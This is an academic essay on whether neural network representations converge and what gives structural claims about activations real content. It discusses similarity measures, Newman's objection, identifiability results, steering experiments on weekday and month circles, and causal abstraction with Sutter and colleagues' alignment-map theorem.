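*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and disregards exact distances, while CKA covers all pairs and depends on distances. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a measure that covers the whole space but disregards exact distances. It takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap generally increased with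 capability, even after correction for chance.

They then gave each shared link the weight exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B|/*t*), where *d*_A and *d*_B are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. As they decreased *t*, which requires closer agreement, the trend flattened. But the test soon becomes very strict. At *t* = 1, a link twice as long in one network as in the other gets a weight of 0.5. At *t* = 0.01, a difference of 5% reduces the weight to less than 0.01, so networks whose distances agreed to within a few per cent could fail the test.

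Shi and colleagues think these disputes arise largely because the studies use different criteria. They found that about 88% of the shared tree links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap mostly repeats the local evidence. They also traced the loss of the CKA trend at least partly to the correction. For the LLaMA-1 models, correcting the best score over all layers changed the correlation between size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes, neither figure means much alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four model families they tested. The question of global convergence remains open.

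Shi and colleagues tested whether the models in 136 pairs of vision and language models order distances the same way and differ only in how far apart those distances are spaced. They first fitted the squared distances in one model to those in the other with a straight line, then allowed any curve that preserves their order. The curve typically explained only about another 0.1% of the discrepancy or less, so the models also differ in which pairs of items are closer.

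All these claims about convergence have content, since each could have turned out false. But even if two networks agreed closely, we could not infer from that what either one represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger criterion for what fixes a representation's content, anyone relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

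### Matching points without labels

We can calculate the measures above only if we know which vector in A corresponds to which in B. A harder test withholds this information. Gromov–Wasserstein matching uses just the two tables of distances, and looks for the matching π that minimises

Σ ( *d*_A(*i*, *j*) − *d*_B(π(*i*), π(*j*)) )², over all pairs *i* < *j*.

(The general version also allows an item to be split among several partners, which makes it possible to compare sets of different sizes.)

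Red, orange and yellow are again at 0, 2 and 5, so the distances are 2 from red to orange, 3 from orange to yellow and 5 from red to yellow. A second system has three unlabelled points, *p*, *q* and *r*, with distances of 2.1 between *p* and *r*, 2.9 between *r* and *q*, and 5.1 between *p* and *q*. If we match red with *p*, orange with *r* and yellow with *q*, the total squared difference is 0.03. Exchanging red and yellow raises it to 1.63, and every other matching is worse, so we can use the distances to identify *r* as orange.

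Identifying items from their distances alone could not work if the claim were purely structural, because Newman's construction makes every matching equally good. With a fixed distance, most matchings fail. A hundred items allow about 10¹⁵⁸ matchings, so a method that identified most of the items correctly could hardly have done so by luck. Its success would show that the geometry carries information about which item is which.

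In 2025, Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, a method that translates the vectors one text model produces into the space of another. It learns to do this without having both models' vectors for any text. One requirement is cycle consistency, meaning that a vector should return to its starting point after translation into the other space and back. Cycle consistency alone is not enough, because any one-to-one map, however arbitrary, satisfies it when paired with its inverse. So vec2vec also requires translated vectors to resemble real vectors of the target model, and it requires translation to preserve the similarities between texts, which again depends on a named relation.

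Koepke and colleagues doubt that such results are evidence for convergence. They object that the experiments took place in restricted settings and do not scale to real collections of images and text. They cite a 2025 study in which Schnaus and colleagues blindly matched images with language, using the image collections CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The objection is weaker against translation between two text models, since Koepke and colleagues also found that models of the same kind agree much more closely.

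Symmetry limits any such method. If two systems both place the six colours at the corners of a regular hexagon, the total difference is zero for all twelve of the hexagon's symmetries, so we cannot work out from the distances which corner is red.

Irregular spacing rules out some matchings. If the gap between yellow and green is wider than the other five gaps, which are equal, only the correct matching and its mirror image remain. The mirror image exchanges yellow with green, orange with blue, and red with purple. Making the gap between red and orange wider as well rules it out. Real activations are never perfectly regular, but if their irregularities are no larger than the disagreement between the two systems, the best match may be a rotated one. A researcher who has kept her record of which word produced which vector avoids this problem.

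### Which distance is the right one?

Fixing a distance gives the claim content, but it also commits a structural account to one measure of distance as the right one. Suppose the six colours fall in hue order under cosine similarity but not under ordinary distance. Someone who says the network contains the colour ring must then hold that cosine similarity matters in a way that ordinary distance does not.

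The choice of measure often changes how much two models appear to agree. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on the image collection ImageNet. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% when measured with RSA. They explain that CKA depends mostly on a few broad directions of variation, whereas RSA takes the full ordering of distances into account. Gröger and colleagues cite similar findings from neuroscience, where the choice of measure can greatly change which models seem most like the brain.

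Even the way the vectors are prepared can reverse a result. Shi and colleagues compared BLOOMZ language models of different sizes with vision models, using layers halfway through each network. When they clipped extreme activations and then scaled each vector to length 1, as Huh and colleagues had done, larger language models agreed more with the vision models. The correlation between size and agreement was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap. When they scaled the vectors without clipping, using the same models, images and captions, larger language models agreed less, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92.

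Networks with different distances between their activations can compute the same function, so we cannot settle the matter by looking at what the network does. Suppose a layer has two units and gives red the vector (2, 1), orange (1, 0) and green (4, 5). Red's cosine similarity is 0.89 with orange and 0.91 with green, so green is closer. Now multiply the first unit's activations by 3 and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by 3. The network's outputs do not change, but the vectors are now (6, 1), (3, 0) and (12, 5). Red's similarity is now 0.99 with orange and 0.97 with green, so orange is closer.

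Shi and colleagues show that training can leave this choice open. They repeatedly trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, from different starting weights. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met their standard for agreement on CKA, distances or neighbours. With weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, the runs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples, so the training method could determine distances that the data had not.

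A researcher who says the network contains the ring therefore needs a reason, independent of the network's outputs, to prefer cosine similarity. That reason might come from how the network processes its activations.

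## Does the network itself single out some relations?

A relation among activation vectors is privileged if something other than the structural claim sets it apart from the many relations that Newman's construction supplies. David Lewis thought that nature singles out some properties in this way. For a neural network, we can ask more specifically whether its own workings single out some relations among its activations. They might single out a relation that stays the same under every redescription that preserves what the network computes, or one that later layers depend on.

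### Stretching the last layer

Multiplying one unit's activations by 3 and dividing the next layer's weights on it by 3 changed which colour was most similar to red. This rescaling is a special case of a more general change that leaves a network's outputs the same. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation vector *h* by a matrix *U*, which has one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. The result, *Uh*, contains a score for each word, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. If *h* is replaced by *Ah* and *U* by *UA*⁻¹, where *A* is any invertible matrix, every score and probability stays the same for every input, because (*UA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *Uh*.

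Distances change. Suppose three inputs have the final activation vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is the second, at distance 1, and the third is at distance 2. Let *A* stretch the first axis tenfold. The vectors are now (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbour is now the third. A word whose weights were (3, 1) now has weights (0.3, 1), and its score for the second input is still 3.

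A network's design can limit this freedom. Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If *h* is the direct output of ReLU, the tenfold stretch is still possible, but most rotations are not, because they would produce negative numbers, which ReLU cannot output. If *h* is the direct output of a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, the stretch is impossible too.

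Normalisation imposes a different limit. Many language models divide an activation vector by its root-mean-square length. Stretching one axis before this step changes the lengths of some vectors more than others, and no fixed change to the next weights can undo that. Rotations, reflections and uniform enlargements are still possible, but they preserve cosine similarities and ratios of distances. The case for ordinary distance is therefore stronger before a normalisation step than after it. After it, these models usually multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, and multiplying one constant by ten produces the tenfold stretch.

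We can also stretch the coordinates on paper and rewrite the normalisation step to match. The step then calculates a weighted length in the new coordinates, but this is the same quantity as before. So the length that the network computes when it normalises doesn't depend on the coordinates we use.

### What the outputs determine

Identifiability theorems state how much of a model's interior its outputs determine. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that for a large family of models that predict a label or a word from an input, the outputs determine the representations up to a linear map. To see why, suppose two language models give exactly the same probabilities for every input *x*. Their final vectors, *h*(*x*) and *h*′(*x*), both have *d* dimensions, and their word weights are *u* and *u*′.

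1. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two words *y* and *z* is the difference between their scores, *h*(*x*)·(*u*_y − *u*_z). The models agree on every such ratio, so this equals *h*′(*x*)·(*u*′_y − *u*′_z).
2. Choose *d* pairs of words whose differences in weights are linearly independent in both models. Write these differences as the rows of two matrices, *D* and *D*′. Then *D h*(*x*) = *D*′*h*′(*x*).
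3. Since *D*′ is invertible, *h*′(*x*) = *D*′⁻¹*D h*(*x*). The matrix *D*′⁻¹*D* is the same for all inputs, so it is a single linear map *A*.

Replacing *h* with *Ah* is therefore the only freedom left if the scores are inner products, the two models have the same number of dimensions, the vocabulary is varied enough for step 2, and the probabilities agree exactly. The argument covers only the last layer.

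Invertible linear maps can still put six linearly independent colour vectors in any order. So if a relation is preserved by every such map and holds between red and orange, it also holds between red and green. If we define relations from the activation vectors alone, the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the sixty rings over the others.

The requirement of exact agreement also matters. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies models that agree only approximately, and measures their disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the limit its proof considers, both models become certain of the same answers, so the divergence goes to zero whether or not their representations are alike.

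We can construct such a case with colours. Suppose two models name the colour they receive, and both place the six colours at the corners of a regular hexagon, at distance 1 from the origin. The first arranges them in hue order, and the second in the order red, green, orange, blue, yellow, purple. In both models, each word's weights are *ρ* times the activation vector of its colour, so the correct word scores *ρ* and its closest rivals score *ρ*/2. When *ρ* is 20, both models give the correct word a probability above 0.9999, and as *ρ* grows the divergence between the models approaches zero. But no linear map takes one arrangement to the other, because a linear map would keep red and green opposite each other, as they are in the first model, and in the second they are neighbours.

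This doesn't contradict Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because the two models still disagree about which wrong answers are most likely. When the colour is red, the first model gives "orange" a much higher probability than "green", and the second does the reverse. In the theorem, these tiny probabilities matter as much as the large ones, but in ordinary use they would hardly ever make a difference.

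### The causal inner product

In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed an inner product that doesn't change when we stretch the last layer. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary while the other stays fixed. For example, we can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to the French "roi" without changing the gender. They call an inner product causal if it puts the directions that represent separable concepts at right angles.

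To calculate one, they assume that there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space, and that the values of separable concepts are statistically independent for a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. These assumptions don't determine the relative scale of the concepts. With the simplest choice of scale, the inner product of two word vectors *u* and *v* is *u*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*v*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a table of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary.

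The corresponding squared distance between two activation vectors *h* and *h*′ is (*h* − *h*′)ᵀ*C*(*h* − *h*′), which is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the change in score when *h*′ replaces *h*. Stretching the layer doesn't change the scores, so it doesn't change this distance either.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words with the weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If we move from the activation vector (0, 0) to (1, 0), the four scores change by 1, −1, 0 and 0, which gives a variance of 0.5. If we move from (0, 0) to (0, 2) instead, they change by 0, 0, 2 and −2, and the variance is 2. The input at (1, 0) is therefore nearer to the input at (0, 0) than the input at (0, 2) is, and it stays nearer after the tenfold stretch.

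However, this result depends on counting all words equally. Suppose the first two words make up 90% of ordinary text and we weight the words by how often they occur. The variances are now 0.9 and 0.4, so the third input is the nearer one. Stretching doesn't affect this weighted distance either. So requiring invariance rules out ordinary distance in the last layer but allows a different distance for each way of weighting the words. Park, Choe and Veitch justify equal weights by their assumption about independence, which might not hold for a vocabulary full of rare words and word fragments. If it doesn't, we need another reason to prefer their distance.

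### Circles of weekdays and months

A network computes some relations between activation vectors. In a language model, an operation called attention compares the vectors of different words in a text and uses the results to set how much information passes between them. But the six colour vectors come from six separate runs, and the network never compares them. If later layers "use" the colour ring, this must mean that their responses to the six vectors vary as the ring would lead us to expect. Researchers can test this by changing the activations.

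The best-known experiments of this kind concern days and months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. The days of the week formed a circle in many layers, but not all. Moving a day to another day's place on the circle changed the models' answers accordingly, which suggested that the models add days by going around the circle.

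*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's representations of months are also circular, but to find the month six months after August, it first adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 12, and uses the same features for other kinds of addition. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 4 and 14 occupy the same place, even though they stand for April and February. So the activations contain the circle of months, but the addition depends on other relations.

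This also affects how we should interpret the earlier experiments. If we move August to October's place on the circle, the answer may change only because the model now adds six to ten instead of to eight. The intervention shows that the circle carries information about which month it is. To show that distances round the circle matter, we would need evidence about points between the months, or about how the answer depends on those distances.

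*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where such circles come from. In ordinary text, how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The paper studies word-embedding models, which give each word one vector and learn only from how often words occur together. In these models, the inner product of two vectors approximately reflects how much more often the words occur together than expected by chance. Karkada and colleagues prove that if this quantity depends only on the interval between the months, the coordinates of the months rise and fall in waves over the year. The slowest wave usually has the largest amplitude, so the two main directions of variation show a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

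The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues took statistics for 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia and deleted the entries for pairs of months. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions still put the months in the correct order (the researchers left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

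So the inner product is special because of how these models learn, not just because a researcher picked it. But Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics of the text and did not intervene on the activations, so their results leave open the possibility that a network acquires a circle from its training data without any later layer depending on it.

### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the places between the days. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activation vectors in layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages and a second curve to the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The outputs formed a loop too, because the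 model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to the days next to it.

For each pair of days, they replaced the activation vector with each of 50 points on a path from one day's average to the other's, and recorded the outputs. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, whereas along a straight line it jumped between non-neighbouring days. They also totalled how far the outputs departed from the curve of normal outputs over each path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 on curved paths and 0.93 on straight ones, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. Similar experiments with letters and people's ages gave the same pattern.

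They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the curve of normal outputs. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, these paths averaged 0.77 for weekdays, and straight lines averaged 0.42. For ages, the averages were much lower, at 0.47 and 0.24.

Newman's objection suggests also testing curves that connect the days in other orders. Seven days can form 360 different rings, and we could fit a curve through the averages for any of them. Steering along a scrambled curve would also take the outputs through all seven days, but in the scrambled order, so the smooth succession of days is partly a product of the order in which the curve connects them. The results for straight lines provide some evidence against scrambled curves, because a scrambled curve would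 have to pass directly between days that aren't neighbours, and direct paths between such days produced less normal outputs. Steering along scrambled curves would be a more direct test.

Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves match closely. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for straight-line distances between activations. But they calculated length along the activation curve by adding up ordinary distances, which change if we stretch the coordinates. The steering results don't have this weakness, because if we stretch the activations and adjust the rest of the network to compensate, each point on the curve still produces the same output and straight lines remain straight.

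They also define a distance, the pullback geometry, that largely avoids the problem. It measures a small change in the activations by how much it changes the outputs. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change *v* in the activations into the resulting change in the outputs, and let *g* measure the size of changes in the outputs. The squared length of *v* is then *v*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*gJv*. A stretch replaces *v* by *Av* and *J* by *JA*⁻¹, so this length doesn't change. For technical reasons, they also add a small amount of ordinary distance, which does change. Apart from this addition, a change in the activations has zero length if it has no effect on the outputs being measured. The distance therefore depends on the task. Two states that are far apart when the model names weekdays may be close together when it does something else.

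One of their experiments is less informative than the others. They trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, then compared distances between its activations with distances between its "output distributions" over the car's position. But they calculated those distributions from the ordinary distance between the activation vector and each position's average vector, so some agreement was guaranteed. The network's images are better evidence. At points along a straight path between two activations, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, whereas along the curve it moved smoothly up the hill.

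Wurgaft et al. and Feucht et al. studied the same version of Llama, and their conclusions are compatible. By layer 28 of 32, the model has probably computed most of the answer. The circle could affect how the model turns that answer into probabilities even if it plays no part in the addition. Anyone who claims that the network uses a circle should therefore say which layers use it and for what.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite the work on language statistics and on steering in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where they discuss which descriptions of a network's interior are worth having. They think an algorithm found in a network will help us predict its behaviour on new inputs only if it works through "vehicles native to how the system works". They suggest that linear maps may be a reasonable partial guide to these vehicles, but that researchers will probably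 also have to deal with more complex geometries. On this view, a relation is privileged because it helps us predict what the network will do on new inputs.

### Two answers from consciousness science

Researchers who describe conscious experience by its structure also face Newman's objection. In *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, Lyre (2022) considers how the brain can represent the outside world. The senses turn light, pressure and chemicals alike into nerve signals, so the brain receives only a pattern of differences, which doesn't reveal the nature of the stimuli. If the brain had only the abstract structure of these differences, its states could represent anything with the same structure.

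Lyre's answer follows Russell's letter to Newman. Brains exist in space and time, so some spatial and temporal relations can pass from the world into the brain unchanged. For example, if something touches two spots on your arm one after the other, it excites two separate nerve fibres in the same order. For other qualities, Lyre relies on the overlap between the senses. We can see that a surface in the sun is black and also feel that it is hot, and he thinks such overlaps extend the connection with the world to the whole system.

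This answer doesn't carry over to the colour ring. The vectors for red and orange are usually values of the same units on different occasions, so there is no physical distance between them to correspond to their difference in hue. Engineers can also move a network to another chip, or spread a layer over several chips, without changing any activation. The closest counterpart to Lyre's relations is position in the input. A language model receives information about the order of the words, and in many image networks neighbouring units respond to neighbouring patches of the picture. These relations pass from the input into the network because of how its units are connected, not because of their physical location.

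The same point may apply to the brain. If two nerve fibres lay further apart but kept their connections and timing, it is hard to see why the brain would represent the touches differently. Lyre's question is also different from the researcher's. He wants to explain how a brain can refer to relations outside it. She can already name any relation among activations, and needs to know which of them matter to how the network works.

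In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner argues that the problem disappears if we define structural claims more carefully. On the usual definition, experience has a certain structure if the items in the structure are properties of experience and the relation between them exists, which Newman's construction guarantees. Kleiner therefore also requires a higher-order property of experience, such as the similarity between two shades of red, that corresponds to the relation. Beyond existing and relating the right number of things, this property must persist through every change in experience that preserves the relation and disappear in every other change.

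For example, suppose the relation holds between red and orange and between orange and yellow, but not between red and green. The corresponding property of experience (perhaps that the two colours look alike) must then be present when someone sees red and orange, remain when she sees orange and yellow, and be absent when she sees red and green. Newman's construction cannot guarantee that experience has any such property.

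Kleiner's definition carries over to neural networks better than Lyre's answer does, because researchers can easily vary a network's inputs and activations. For a pair of weekdays, a candidate for the higher-order property is that the model gives one day noticeable probability when the other is the answer. This seems to hold for neighbouring days but not for days on opposite sides of the week.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a property. "Matched with people who sit side by side" would count for any ring if we chose the seating to suit. Kleiner can exclude it for consciousness because nobody experiences the seating when they look at colours. For a network we need a different restriction, and the obvious one is that the property must affect what the network does. Kleiner suggests that his proposal may belong with other attempts to separate real relations from fictitious ones, but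 leaves open whether it works outside consciousness science.

He also concludes that a structural claim cannot be about a relation whose only automorphism is the trivial one. By this standard, a structural claim could be about a ring but not about a ranking or a timeline. This would be a serious problem, since dates are among the structures for which researchers have the best evidence. But his formal definition doesn't seem to have this consequence. It depends on whether a change takes related items to related items, and a change from 1900 and 1901 to 1901 and 1902 does so, even though no automorphism of a finite timeline moves every year forward by one.

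### Invariance and use

If a researcher says that the network itself singles out the relation that forms the colour ring, she is making a claim about the network's mechanism. She may mean that the relation is invariant, meaning it is the same in every description of the network that preserves its computation. Ordinary distance in the last layer is not invariant, which gives her a reason to reject it, but many other distances are invariant, including some that nothing in the network depends on.

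Or she may mean that later layers use the relation. In that case, moving red's activation vector along the ring towards orange's should gradually change the network's later behaviour from what is normal for red to what is normal for orange, without passing through what is normal for green. Whether this happens could depend on the layer and the task.

The ring's abstract form cannot settle either claim. If we set to zero all the weights through which the ring can affect later layers, the six vectors will still form the same ring, with the same distances between them, but nothing the network does will depend on it.

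## Do causal constraints give the claim content?

A claim about what a network would do if someone changed its activations seems to require more than Newman's construction can provide. Philosophers had already tried using similar claims as a remedy in a dispute about when a physical system carries out a computation.

### Rocks and computations

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a simple account of computation, almost any physical system implements any computation. On that account, a system implements a computation if we can match its physical states with the computation's states so that they occur in the right order.

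Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock for four seconds. The rock warms or cools slightly, so its physical condition is different in each second. We can call its conditions in the first and third seconds "A" and its conditions in the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. By grouping the conditions differently, we can match the rock to any other machine that runs for four steps. As in Newman's proof, we get the match by defining the states to fit.

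This grouping covers only what actually happened, whereas a machine's rules also determine what it would do in other circumstances. In 1996 David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also behave correctly in those other circumstances. As Geiger and colleagues describe his account, the physical system must divide into parts whose causal relations match the machine's rules. If the machine has three switches, for example, each switch needs its own physical counterpart, and all eight settings must lead to the right next setting, including settings that never occur. Our description of the rock fails this test because it has no counterparts for the switches and doesn't cover what the rock would do in any other condition.

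### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's idea more precise. It treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, where a rule determines each variable's value from the values of others. The test is whether changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

The standard example is a task that psychologists use to test whether children and animals can compare relations. Someone sees two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if the items are the same in both pairs or different in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. For red, red, green, blue, the output is "no" because the first two items are the same and the last two differ. An obvious algorithm calculates *B*₁ (whether the first two are the same) and *B*₂ (whether the last two are the same), then compares them.

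A network could give all the right outputs without working this way. Researchers test whether it works this way with interchange interventions, which replace a value in one run with its value from another. Suppose we run the algorithm on red, red, green, blue, but give *B*₂ the value it has for green, blue, red, red. *B*₂ changes from "different" to "same" while *B*₁ remains "same", so the output changes to "yes". In the network, we run the second input, record the activations that supposedly carry *B*₂, copy them into the run on the first input, and compute the later layers. If those activations carry *B*₂, the network's output should also change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

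The simplest case is a network in which separate groups of units carry *B*₁ and *B*₂. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that takes numbers as its items. Two units in its first layer apply ReLU to the differences *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, so a negative difference becomes zero. If the first two items are equal, both units are zero. Otherwise, exactly one is positive. So this pair of units carries *B*₁, and another pair carries *B*₂ in the same way.

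Trained networks rarely have separate groups of neurons for *B*₁ and *B*₂, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function *φ* that turns a layer's activation vector *h* into a list *φ*(*h*) of the same length. They assign some of the list's coordinates to *B*₁ and others to *B*₂, and leave the rest unassigned. To replace *B*₂, they calculate *φ*(*h*) for both inputs, copy the coordinates for *B*₂ from one list to the other, and apply *φ*⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others developed the usual method of finding such a map, distributed alignment search, which trains *φ* to make the network's outputs after these swaps agree with the algorithm's. On the equality task they found no suitable groups of neurons, but a rotation of the layer's coordinates worked as *φ*.

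A more complicated map can do some of the computation itself. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a circuit calculates *B*₁ and, separately, the final answer, which it copies to its output. It never calculates *B*₂ as a separate value. But we can work out *B*₂ from *B*₁ and the final answer, because the answer is "yes" exactly when *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. So we can redescribe the circuit's two internal values as *B*₁ and *B*₂. If we then swap in a new *B*₂, the inverse map computes the new final answer and writes it into the circuit. Every test succeeds, but the inverse map has carried out the algorithm's last step. No linear map could do this, because whether two values agree is not a weighted sum of them. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit implements the algorithm.

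### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this kind almost always exists. According to their Theorem 1, if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
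2. Different inputs produce different activation vectors in every layer.
3. In every layer and for every possible output, there is some activation vector from which the rest of the network produces that output, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

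The main idea of the proof is clearest if *B*₁ and *B*₂ belong to the same layer.

1. Choose *φ* so that each new coordinate identifies the input all by itself. This is possible because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. The coordinate for *B*₁ then determines the value of *B*₁, since it determines the whole input, and the same is true for *B*₂.
2. Suppose red, red, green, blue is input 17 and green, blue, red, red is input 42. If we swap *B*₂ from input 42 into the run on input 17, the coordinate for *B*₁ identifies input 17 and the coordinate for *B*₂ identifies input 42. No single input produces this mixture, so we are still free to choose which activation vector *φ*⁻¹ sends it to.
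3. Work out what the algorithm would do. *B*₁ is "same" for input 17 and *B*₂ is "same" for input 42, so it would answer "yes". By assumption 3, some activation vector makes the network answer "yes". Slightly different vectors have the same effect, so there are uncountably many to choose from. Let *φ*⁻¹ send the mixture to one that we have not used yet.
4. Do the same for every other mixture. There are only countably many mixtures, so suitable vectors never run out. Finally, extend *φ* to all the remaining vectors in a way that keeps it invertible.

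If the algorithm's variables belong to several layers, we repeat the construction layer by layer and use the spare neurons to keep track of earlier values.

In this construction the network contributes very little to a swapped run. We look up the algorithm's answer when we define *φ*, and if the answer is "yes", we choose a vector that the later layers turn into the output "yes". Assumption 5 is necessary for runs without a swap, because *φ* and *φ*⁻¹ cancel out in those runs and the network has to compute the answer itself.

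Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable. They prove, for example, that transformers (the type of network behind most language models) satisfy assumption 2 with probability 1 when their weights are random. But this proof assumes that weights and activations have unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word texts, so no single coordinate on a real computer could identify every text. In practice a map would have to spread this information over many coordinates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map.

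### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of maps to find out what maps people can learn in practice. The simplest picked out groups of neurons without changing their activations. The linear maps could rotate or reflect the activation space. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which can also bend it.

For the equality task, they trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each on lists of four random numbers until it was more than 99% accurate. With non-linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that calculates *B*₁ and *B*₂ was nearly perfect in all three layers. With linear maps, it was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so someone who used only linear maps might infer that the network no longer uses these values by the third layer.

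The results for untrained networks are more troubling, because a network with random weights cannot do the task, yet the most complex maps still achieved an IIA of over 80%. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

Other experiments tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA and uses the pattern to choose the next name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only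 in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

A network that can't do a task can still match an algorithm for it perfectly. The tests that make up the IIA involve swaps, and after a swap the inverse map can set the network's activations to a vector that produces the right output. Theorem 1 does not cover these networks, because they violate assumption 5.

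The Pythia models in the experiments date from 2023, and the largest is tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from the results how hard it would be to learn such maps for today's leading models. But the theorem doesn't require a small network, and assumption 4 is easier to satisfy in a large one.

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task was to look at six items, arranged in three pairs, and answer "yes" if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair also matched. One algorithm, "And-Or", checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then answers "yes" if both are true. Another, "And-Or-And", checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either is true. The two algorithms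 always give the same answer.

When the network was trained to use And-Or-And in its second layer, linear maps gave a perfect score for And-Or-And and about 0.75 for And-Or. When it was trained to use And-Or, they gave a perfect score for And-Or and about 0.65 for And-Or-And. With non-linear maps, these differences almost completely vanished. This is good evidence that a high IIA from a non-linear map does not tell us which algorithm a network uses. It is weaker evidence that linear maps can identify the algorithm, because the training had stored each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it.

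### The algorithm that nobody could match

One algorithm for the equality task had an IIA that stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would give on a yes–no task. This algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues call "identity of first argument", copies the first item and then does everything else in a single step.

They suspected that the non-linear map lacked capacity. Its IIA on its own training swaps exceeded 0.99 when they trained it on 1,000 swaps, but was at most 0.55 when they trained it on 1,280,000. The network's activations seem to contain the first item, since 1,280,000 random inputs all produced different vectors. But training had pushed many of these vectors very close together. In the third layer, the closest vectors for inputs with the same values of *B*₁ and *B*₂ were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values. A map therefore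 has to separate nearly identical vectors to copy the first item.

This result helps to explain a puzzling remark in Geiger and colleagues' discussion of the theorem, that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. The remark is true of "identity of first argument" but not in general, since reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for several other algorithms, including maps for untrained language models. So a defender of causal abstraction cannot dismiss the theorem by saying that such maps cannot be found in practice. The learned maps need not resemble the one in the proof, but they show the same problem.

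Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it depends on complete information about the network and its activations. They suggest that a map gives real understanding only if it works beyond its training data. To test this, they trained maps for the 410-million-weight Pythia model on some names and tested them on others. Even complex maps failed in the untrained model. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high.

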